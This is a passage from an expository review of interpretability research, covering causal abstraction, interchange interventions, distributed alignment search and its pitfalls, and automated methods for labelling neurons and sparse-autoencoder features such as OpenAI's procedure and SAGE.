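The ReLUs can be understood as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up values at a limited number of points. Many neurons respond to the same frequency, but their waves are shifted by different amounts. Their combined output approximates an integral, and the weights alone are enough to bound the error. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the proofs for modular addition and group operations gave meaningful guarantees, and more detailed explanations gave better ones.

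Yip and colleagues' result may also explain why some of the proofs about card rearrangements failed. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing pairs of vectors approximate the full sum in a similar way, but they did not test this.

### Axioms for checking each step

Researchers can also check an explanation's individual steps without proving anything about every input. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes a set of axioms for this purpose and uses the modular-addition transformer as a test case. The axioms treat an explanation as a sequence of steps, each of which corresponds to a part of the network, and allow an error of up to ε. They include these requirements:

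- After each step, the result of all the steps so far has to be close to what the network has computed by that point.
- Each step has to be accurate by itself when it receives the right input.
- Replacing the first part of the network with the corresponding steps of the explanation should hardly change the output.

Accurate individual steps don't guarantee an accurate result, because their errors can add up. On a 12-hour clock, where the numbers are 30° apart, a result that is off by 10° is still closest to the right number. If two steps are each off by 10° in the same direction, the result is off by 20° and closest to a neighboring number.

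The 93–98% figures from Nanda and colleagues are evidence about whether the network's internal values match the explanation. The researchers also replaced 433 neurons with formulas, which tests whether the explanation can substitute for part of the network. The axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* require both kinds of evidence. The paper criticises the usual measure based on interchange interventions because that measure does not directly check whether internal values are equivalent. The paper presents its axioms as necessary conditions that may not always be sufficient, so an explanation could satisfy them all and still be wrong.

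### Why larger models are harder

Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem as a network gets more complicated. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their single-head transformers. A simplified version of the combined attention weights had only a small error. But when they simplified the embedding, query and key weights separately, they had to assume that the three errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

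In a deep network, this would happen repeatedly. If each of ten layers could at worst triple an error, the worst-case bound on an initial error of 0.001 would grow to about 59, even if the errors mostly cancelled out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation. They suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

Manual work is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of it for one layer and one task, and people have also had to write the compact proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* calls this the main bottleneck for larger models and proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a network trained to rewrite another model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. A proof still requires a precise statement of what counts as correct, which is easy for addition but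 not for most of what people ask a language model to do.

Large models do not necessarily add the way small ones do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which can answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, times of day and ordinary sums, even though the month question is addition modulo 12 and the Clock would be an obvious way to do it.

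## Matching a language model to a combination of simple algorithms

The proofs about small arithmetic networks require a description of how the weights do the computation. Researchers who study language models usually test a less detailed description. They write down a small algorithm, called a high-level model, and check whether some activation in the network plays the same role as a variable in the algorithm. This check is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which holds that a network implements a high-level model if swapping an internal value changes the network's output as the high-level model predicts.

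Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, with a + b as an intermediate result. A researcher could test this in three steps:

1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activation that supposedly holds a + b, which is 9 here.
2. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the same activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

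Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Here, 4 + 5 + 6 is the source and 1 + 2 + 3 is the base. If the activation doesn't affect the output, the network still outputs 6. If it holds only a, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the whole sum, the output is 15. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis that the activation holds a + b, but doesn't prove it, because an activation that holds b + c would also give 1 + 11 = 12. With 4 + 6 + 9 as the source, the output would be 13 if the activation holds a + b and 16 if it holds b + c.

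Researchers therefore make many swaps and measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the behaviour, whereas an interchange intervention can also test whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

### Finding where the network keeps a variable

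Early work on causal abstraction assigned each variable to particular neurons. But networks often spread a value over many neurons that also carry other values. In an invented example, two neurons jointly hold a + b and c:

neuron 1 = (a + b) + 2c

neuron 2 = (a + b) − 2c

The two neurons' activations are 9 and −3 on the base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and 21 and −3 on the source input, 4 + 5 + 6. Swapping neuron 1 transfers c along with a + b, so the network outputs 15. Swapping neuron 2 changes nothing because its activation is the same on both inputs. To transfer only a + b, the researcher has to swap the average of the two activations and keep their difference unchanged. The activations become 15 and 3, which represent a + b = 9 and c = 3, and the network outputs 12.

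Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the activation vector so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. In the example, a 45° rotation gives one coordinate proportional to the neurons' average and another proportional to their difference. The method swaps some of the new coordinates, rotates the vector back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference between the network's output and the high-level model's prediction. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in work that trains a network to match an algorithm.

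The search therefore optimises for agreement with the hypothesis being tested. A high score may mean that the network uses the variable, or only that the search was flexible enough to find something that behaves like it.

### Four algorithms for a price range

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this search to Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale*. Alpaca is a language model with 7 billion weights, based on Meta's LLaMA and trained to follow instructions. Their version also learns how many coordinates a variable needs, so researchers don't have to try different numbers. They gave Alpaca the price of an item and told it to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

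They compared four high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the result together with the upper limit.
- **Left and right boundary:** Check each limit separately and say yes if the price passes both checks.
- **Midpoint distance:** Find the middle of the range and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range.
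- **Bracket identity:** Store both limits as a single variable and compare the price with them at the end.

One test of the left boundary model uses a base with a range of $3 to $8 and a price of $2. The price is below the lower limit, so the answer is no. The source has a range of $1 to $6 and a price of $5, which is above the lower limit. If the result of the source's lower-limit check replaces the result in the base, the model should output yes, because $2 is below the base's upper limit of $8.

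| High-level model | Interchange intervention accuracy | Approximate accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Left and right boundary | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint distance | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | 60% |

These are the best scores over several layers and token positions. Accuracy can reach 90% even though Alpaca got only 85% of the questions right, because a swap occasionally puts the network in a better state. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two limits. The version with both checks scores slightly lower than the version with one, but it is more specific. It still scored 71% on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, so Alpaca may use the same mechanism there and narrowly miss the right answer.

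The scores of the other two algorithms are harder to interpret. They are only 10 to 12 percentage points higher than a random rotation's score, but someone who saw only the 70% might think the midpoint account was mostly right.

### Keeping an algorithm only where it fits

A hypothesis with 70% accuracy may describe the network correctly on many inputs and incorrectly on the rest, or it may be misleading everywhere but often happen to predict the right output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes keeping a simple algorithm only for the inputs on which it is faithful, and combining several such algorithms into one hypothesis.

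They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no errors on the task, which has 1,000 possible inputs. They then tested seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable. In three of them, the variable is a single input number, so nothing has been added yet. In three others, it is the sum of two numbers (x + y, y + z or x + z), and in the last, it is the sum of all three.

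The last model is trivial because it predicts only that swapping the variable will replace the base's answer with the source's. That prediction holds whenever the swapped coordinates carry everything that affects the answer, regardless of how the network does the addition.

With distributed alignment search, the team could locate x, y and z separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between those layers, only the trivial hypothesis was fully accurate. Among the pairs, x + y scored best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use x but not z when it gets to y.

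Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network can be at different stages of the calculation at the same layer, depending on the input. For example, it may already have added x and y for some inputs but not for others. A combined model can represent this by using different variables for different inputs. As an illustration, they describe a network that adds x and y first if x is at most 3, y and z first if x is from 4 to 6, and all three at once if x is larger.

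The team didn't choose the groups of inputs by hand. Their procedure works like this:

1. For each simple algorithm, take every pair of inputs and swap the variable in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both outputs match the predictions, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by their total score. Add them to a group in that order as long as the average score of the pairs in the group stays at or above a chosen threshold.
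3. Compare the groups for the different algorithms and assign the largest one to its algorithm. Remove those inputs and repeat the procedure with the rest.
4. When no algorithm meets the threshold on any more inputs, leave the remaining ones to the trivial model.

Suppose there are only four inputs, A, B, C and D. For one algorithm, the pairs AB and AC score 1, BC scores 0.5, and all pairs with D score 0. The pairs among A, B and C average 2.5/3, or 83%. Adding D would lower the average to 2.5/6, or 42%. The algorithm therefore covers three inputs at a threshold of 80%, but only two at a threshold of 100%, because BC scores below 1.

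Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs covered by non-trivial algorithms the strength of the hypothesis:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model / all inputs)

Strength is a kind of specificity because the hypothesis is a claim about the intermediate steps for every input it covers. In the example, the strength is 75% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one.

The method loosens an earlier approach. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs in which every swap between two members succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid, because two inputs can't be in the same set if even one swap between them fails.

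### How many inputs the combinations covered

For the addition task, the team analysed layer 7 with thresholds of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%. At thresholds of 90% and above, combinations covered more inputs than the algorithms in them did alone. For example, combining x + y with either x or y covered more inputs than x + y, x or y alone. The combination of all the simple algorithms covered the most inputs at high thresholds. At 80%, the combinations had no advantage.

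The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The operator between X and Y can be "and" or "or", and "not" is optional before X, before Y and before the parentheses. X and Y can each be true or false, so there are 64 possible inputs. The team again trained GPT-2 small until it made no errors.

One way to solve the task is to work from the inside out. For "not (not X and Y)", this means working out "not X", joining it to Y with "and", then negating the result. Another way is to apply the outer "not" to each part first. By De Morgan's laws, this turns "and" into "or", so the expression becomes "X or not Y". The team split both methods into simple high-level models with one variable each and tested these models at layer 10.

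At 100% accuracy, the individual algorithms covered at most half of the inputs. One combination covered 75% by assigning some inputs to a model whose variable is X and others to a model whose variable is X after the inner operator. Another covered 88%, or about 56 of the 64 inputs, by combining the inner operator with the value of X after both the inner and outer operators, which is a step in the De Morgan method. At 80% accuracy, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own.

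A researcher could therefore describe all 64 inputs with one algorithm that fails on up to a fifth of the swaps, or cover fewer inputs and have every swap succeed. Combining simple algorithms improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

The combinations covered more inputs partly because of how the procedure builds them. It starts with the largest group that any single algorithm can cover and then adds others, so a combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member. Only the size of the improvement is informative. The procedure also forms the groups from successful swaps and then counts the same swaps as evidence. For the logic task, the team trained each alignment on 4,096 examples, which is also the number of possible ordered pairs of inputs, so most of the swaps had probably appeared in training. Overlap is less of a concern for the addition task, which has about a million ordered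 pairs, because the team trained on 256,000 examples.

A group's accuracy also reflects only activation swaps between its own members, and the team did not test swaps between groups. The procedure produces a list of inputs for each algorithm but no rule that explains why the network would treat the groups differently.

### From a group of inputs to a missing variable

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use such groups to work out what is wrong with a hypothesis. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 small on a task where the right answer is true if

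(A and B) or C

Here A, B and C each represent whether two tokens in the prompt are the same or different, and each is true half of the time. The team began with a deliberately vague hypothesis that an activation holds the final answer. Distributed alignment search found an activation in layer 7 that seemed to do this, with an accuracy of about 78%.

They then looked for a group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs could be swapped successfully in both directions. In most of these inputs, A and B were not both true, so the answer depended only on C. The activation apparently held C rather than the final answer. If A and B are both true in the source but C is false, the hypothesis predicts that the swap will carry over the answer "true". But the swap transfers only the false C, so the network outputs "false" if A and B are not both true in the base.

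This explanation also accounts for the size of the score. An activation that held only C would match the vague hypothesis in 13 of 16 random swaps, or 81%, close to the 78% the team observed.

In most of the remaining inputs, A and B were both true. That makes the answer true whatever C is, so swaps within that group succeed trivially. Most failures occurred in swaps between the groups, where the procedure of Pîslar and colleagues doesn't count them.

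Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable and found a nearly perfect match for it at another token position in the same layer. An earlier, less accurate match for this variable then led them to A. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole hierarchy of variables. They also trained classifiers to predict which group an input belonged to. These worked on inputs they had not used to form the groups, which makes it less likely that the groups are due to chance.

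The analysis included only prompts that the network answered correctly, to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task. This restriction hardly matters here because the network was right 99.7% of the time. On a task with more errors, it would conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that an explanation should account for mistakes too.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

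All these studies use rotations to translate between activations and variables. Rotations are linear maps, so they can find a variable only if the network stores it along certain directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks may store some information in other ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map.

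Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect match then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Each layer must retain enough information to identify the input and, for every possible output, have some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that language models satisfy these assumptions at least approximately.

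Roughly speaking, the map can work like an enormous lookup table. If the activations for 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6 identify these sums, the map can use one part of its code for a + b and another for everything else. After the swap, it converts the new combination into an activation that makes the network output 12. It could do the same for b + c, or for a variable that the network never computes. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

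The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that a researcher could find it by training. The team therefore trained non-linear maps on several networks. One small network receives four vectors and has to determine whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The accuracy of two hypotheses about its intermediate steps dropped in the third layer with linear maps, as in earlier work, but was almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. With non-linear maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights. A third algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the non-linear maps were still too small.

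They also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the name-choosing task. Their high-level model has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still match them to this algorithm. When the weights were random, the match was perfect for models of every size. With a large enough non-linear map, the match for the largest model was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

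Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow non-linear maps, a perfect score may reveal nothing about the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass the same tests even without a powerful learned map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another could check for "A but not B" and "B but not A" and combine the results.

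The network had two hidden layers with three neurons each. The team tested two algorithms and counted the ways to assign an algorithm's intermediate results to groups of neurons so that every interchange intervention succeeded. They found 159 such assignments, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute.

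Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of successful assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem. In part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits.

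Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such tiny networks, but they think someone would need to show why the problem disappears in larger ones. In their experiments, looking for the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different account just because it has one more component.

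How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Several explanations may serve equally well if a researcher wants only to predict or control the network's behaviour, but a perfect score for one algorithm isn't enough to show that Alpaca checks two limits rather than doing something else. Wu and colleagues similarly concede that a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

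### Restricting the map

A common response to the dilemma is to keep the map linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, so the assumption of linearity may not hold everywhere. More recent studies still make it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the study of how Llama calculates with months and weekdays, swaps linear subspaces, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses a linear map and cites the 2025 result as a reason.

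Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their problem does not arise with linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem that does. It describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The model is then given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but isn't connected to anything later in the model. The gender neuron can't affect the verb, so an explanation in which "man" leads to "is" and "woman" leads to "are" would be unfaithful.

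A linear map can still make this look true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that another direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activations are (−3, −1) for "man" and (3, −1) for "woman". If the map treats the diagonal between the two directions as one variable, replacing its value for "man" with its value for "woman" adds 3 to both coordinates. The result is (0, 2), and the model now continues with "are". The swap makes a difference in gender change the grammatical number, which never happens when the model runs by itself.

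Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and real models often have such directions without anyone adding a neuron. They report finding parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, verb agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Requiring the map to be linear therefore rules out the lookup tables of the 2025 proof but still allows some false matches.

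### Testing on new inputs and random networks

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. For the name task, Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy was low, so the map had apparently memorised something about the training names. But it had done well on new sentences with names from training, so testing it on a random held-out part of the data would not have exposed the problem.

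The Alpaca results generalised much better to new prompts. Wu and colleagues searched for the left boundary variable using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49. They then tested the same rotation on the range from $2.51 to $5.51, where its accuracy was 95%, compared with 94% on the original range. The hypothesis with two checks scored 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A map that had memorised particular prices or answers would probably have failed these tests.

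They also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. Accuracy reached 69% at some positions, about the same as the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. It fell to 0% on the tests with new ranges, contexts and answers, and also when they applied the same rotation to another random network. This comparison makes the scores of 70% and 72% for the midpoint and bracket models look even weaker.

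*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to many randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

If 2 of 99 randomised networks match or beat the real one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The non-linear maps for the name task would fail this test, because they matched the random Pythia models perfectly.

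The test would also be useful for combined algorithms, since choosing a separate group of inputs for each algorithm creates more opportunities for chance matches. If the whole procedure covered 75% of the logic inputs in a randomised GPT-2 small, the same coverage in the trained model would be little evidence that it uses those algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

Neither response necessarily detects a parasite feature. Its two directions may work the same way on new sentences, and they may be a product of training that a random network would lack. To rule out a parasite feature, a researcher would need evidence that the direction separating the inputs affects the output when the model runs normally.

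## Correcting the labels of neurons and features with counterexamples

Researchers test a label such as "this neuron activates on days of the week" with a second language model, because a computer can't run a label in words as it can run the algorithms in the previous section. They give the second model the label and some text, ask it to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token, and compare its predictions with the real activations. Language models usually write the labels too, because a large model has too many parts for people to describe by hand.

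### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this procedure at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain:** GPT-4 sees passages on which the neuron activates strongly, along with the activations, and writes a short label.
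2. **Simulate:** GPT-4 sees the label and passages without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score:** The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For example, predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 10 for real activations of 0, 0, 1 and 2 would score 1, even though each prediction is five times the real value.

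Most labels scored poorly. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary written for a course, the average score in layer 10 was 0.147, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the activations. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, and said that most of these were not very interesting.

The team then tried to improve the labels by asking GPT-4 for texts that might contradict them, running GPT-2 on those texts, and having GPT-4 revise the labels in light of the activations. OpenAI's summary lists this among the changes that raised scores, but does not give the size of the gain. Stronger models also wrote better labels, but the improvement was slow, and even GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons, so some good labels may have scored low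 because the simulation was poor.

Later work suggests that the gap between language models and people narrowed. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that language models and people gave similar explanations for features (learned combinations of neurons) in GPT-2. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

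Bills and colleagues also tried keeping the label and changing what it described. They held the simulated activations fixed and searched for a weighted combination of neurons that matched them better. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718. Much of the poor fit may therefore come from labeling single neurons. However, as with distributed alignment search, a high score is partly due to the search itself.

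Even a perfect score would not show what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Later layers might use it to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both uses equally well.

### Testing for all and only the right words

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 highest-scoring labels (those with a score of at least 0.8). They interpreted each as a claim that the neuron activates on all the words and phrases the label describes, and on nothing else.

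To test whether a neuron activated on everything its label covered, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To test whether it activated on nothing else, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% to be valid, and removed mistaken and ambiguous ones.

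On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the words and phrases that fit their labels, and 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons fit the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", activated on "pink" and "violet" but not on "magenta". It also activated on a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

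The labels did better than chance, since labels assigned to random neurons scored zero on a measure that combines the two percentages. The test is also strict. It counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that labels with high scores account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the 50% that the labels missed may be weak activations outside that claim. But weak activations don't explain why the neuron for days of the week failed to activate on "Thursday".

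Within the sample, labels with higher scores from GPT-4 were no more accurate on the new test (correlation −0.1). All the labels scored between 0.8 and 1, so a strong correlation would be hard to see, but a researcher still could not have found the reliable labels by picking those with the highest scores.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the causal role their labels might suggest. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran these swaps, called interchange interventions, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. One task gave GPT-2 XL a sentence about people who play the piano every day, and the correct continuation after "yesterday" was "played".

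They never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They then swapped larger groups of neurons whose labels best fit the concept. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping groups chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layer contained the information, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

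The failure with single neurons is limited evidence against the labels, because a model may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons. Each label could then be accurate even though changing one neuron has no effect. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against them, because anyone who used the labels to choose neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random.

Vague wording made some labels hard to test. Over 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only pizza toppings, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a language with exact meanings, such as a programming language. This would make many labels easier to refute but probably harder to read.

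### Why labels come out too broad

The usual procedure gives the explaining model only the passages with the strongest activations. Suppose a feature activates on words for rain. The top passages mention drizzle, downpours and wet streets, and the label "weather" fits them all. A passage about sunshine would show that this label is too broad, but the procedure leaves it out because the passage doesn't activate the feature.

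The test may then fail to catch the mistake. In this invented example, a language model uses the label to sort 100 passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Fifty activate the feature, and the other 50 are random passages, two of which mention sunny weather.

| Label | Correct with random negatives | Correct with negatives about dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| "Weather" | 98 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
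| "Rain" | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The wrong label does almost as well as the right one on random passages, but no better than chance on passages about sunshine and wind.

Huang and colleagues make the same point about GPT-4's scores, which used ten passages per neuron: five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". If a share *p* of all passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

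1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, this is about 0.5%. The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but it could get a perfect score more than 99 times out of 100.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, say that labels written from top activations are often broad summaries of text that occurs together. They cite evidence that giving the explaining model more context can make its labels vaguer. More examples of the same kind may therefore not help. The explaining model needs examples that look as if they should activate the feature but do not.

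### Near misses and labels made of parts

Most work since 2023 has moved from neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One reason for the change is that many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they activate on several unrelated things. For an activation vector **x**, the autoencoder produces the approximation

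**x** ≈ *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**v**ₙ + constant

Each **v** is a feature's direction in activation space, and each *f* is a number that measures how active the feature is. An encoder calculates the *f* values, most of which are zero on any given token, and a decoder holds the directions. Training penalises the difference between the two sides and the number or total strength of the active features. Training doesn't give the features meanings, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

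*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features were also too broad, and often ignored that a feature can still have several meanings. The paper proposed changes to the test, the label format and the revision method.

For the test, they look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. In the rain example, these would be sentences about sunshine rather than tax law. They report that testing on these sentences exposes biases in existing labelling methods that ordinary tests miss.

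They also build each label out of separate components. This makes the label easier to correct, because a counterexample may refute only one component. If a feature activates on rain and on the word "cats", a researcher can narrow "weather" to "rain" without changing the component about cats. A single sentence covering both would probably become vaguer.

Ma and colleagues revise the labels over several rounds with a tree-based method. The tree lets them develop alternative revisions side by side instead of committing to the first one that helps. They report that the new format and the tree-based method both improve the explanations.

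*NeuronScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to neurons. It breaks a neuron's description into single conditions that a test can refute, then groups those with similar meanings. For example, one neuron's description split into a group about causation and another about the use of prepositions. The method then treats each group as a separate hypothesis and revises it using the neuron's activations.

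### From "n't" to "can't"

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, go further and have a language model design the counterexamples itself. SAGE is an agent that runs experiments on one feature at a time, much like the agents that proposed roles for attention heads. GPT-5 does all the reasoning, in these steps:

1. It reads the ten passages on which the feature activates most strongly and proposes several hypotheses. Its instructions ask it to include at least one about what should *not* activate the feature.
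2. For each hypothesis, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
3. The program runs the text through the model and measures the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the result with the prediction and chooses one of four verdicts.
5. The cycle repeats until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reaches a limit. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final label.

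| Verdict | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text activates the feature strongly, as predicted | The hypothesis goes into the final label |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail or contradict the hypothesis | SAGE drops the hypothesis |
| Refine | The result partly matches the prediction | GPT-5 rewrites the hypothesis and the test |
| Refute | The result directly contradicts the prediction | GPT-5 keeps the hypothesis and writes a different test to find out why |

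"Refute" is a misleading name for this verdict, since the hypothesis survives. The verdict is useful because one test may fail due to an odd sentence rather than a wrong hypothesis.

In one example, SAGE tested a feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia, a public website with automatic labels for features, described it as detecting English negative contractions that use "n't". Under that label, "won't" and "don't" should activate the feature, but the activation was zero on both. The feature did activate on "can't", specifically on the part after "can". The final label therefore describes a detector for the ending of "can't", with moderate activations that occasionally occur on other tokens.

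Two words were enough to refute the original label, but it was an understandable guess. If all the strongest examples contain "can't", "n't" contractions are a natural category for them, and nothing in the examples shows that the rest of the category is missing.

SAGE narrowed another label in the same way. Neuronpedia described a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2b as responding to mentions of synchronization in computer programs, including locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed this in three programming languages. It also tested a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door, and the feature stayed at its baseline. The new label excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

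### How much SAGE improved the labels

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on two measures, using GPT-5 to write the labels for both. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label alone that activate the feature. A sentence counts if its activation exceeds half of the maximum in the original ten passages. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between real activations and those a language model predicts from the label, on passages not used to write it. This second measure is close to the one Bills and colleagues used, but it includes passages with medium and low activations.

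| Model and layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

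Across the twelve layers they tested, average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy rose most in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.12 to 0.67.

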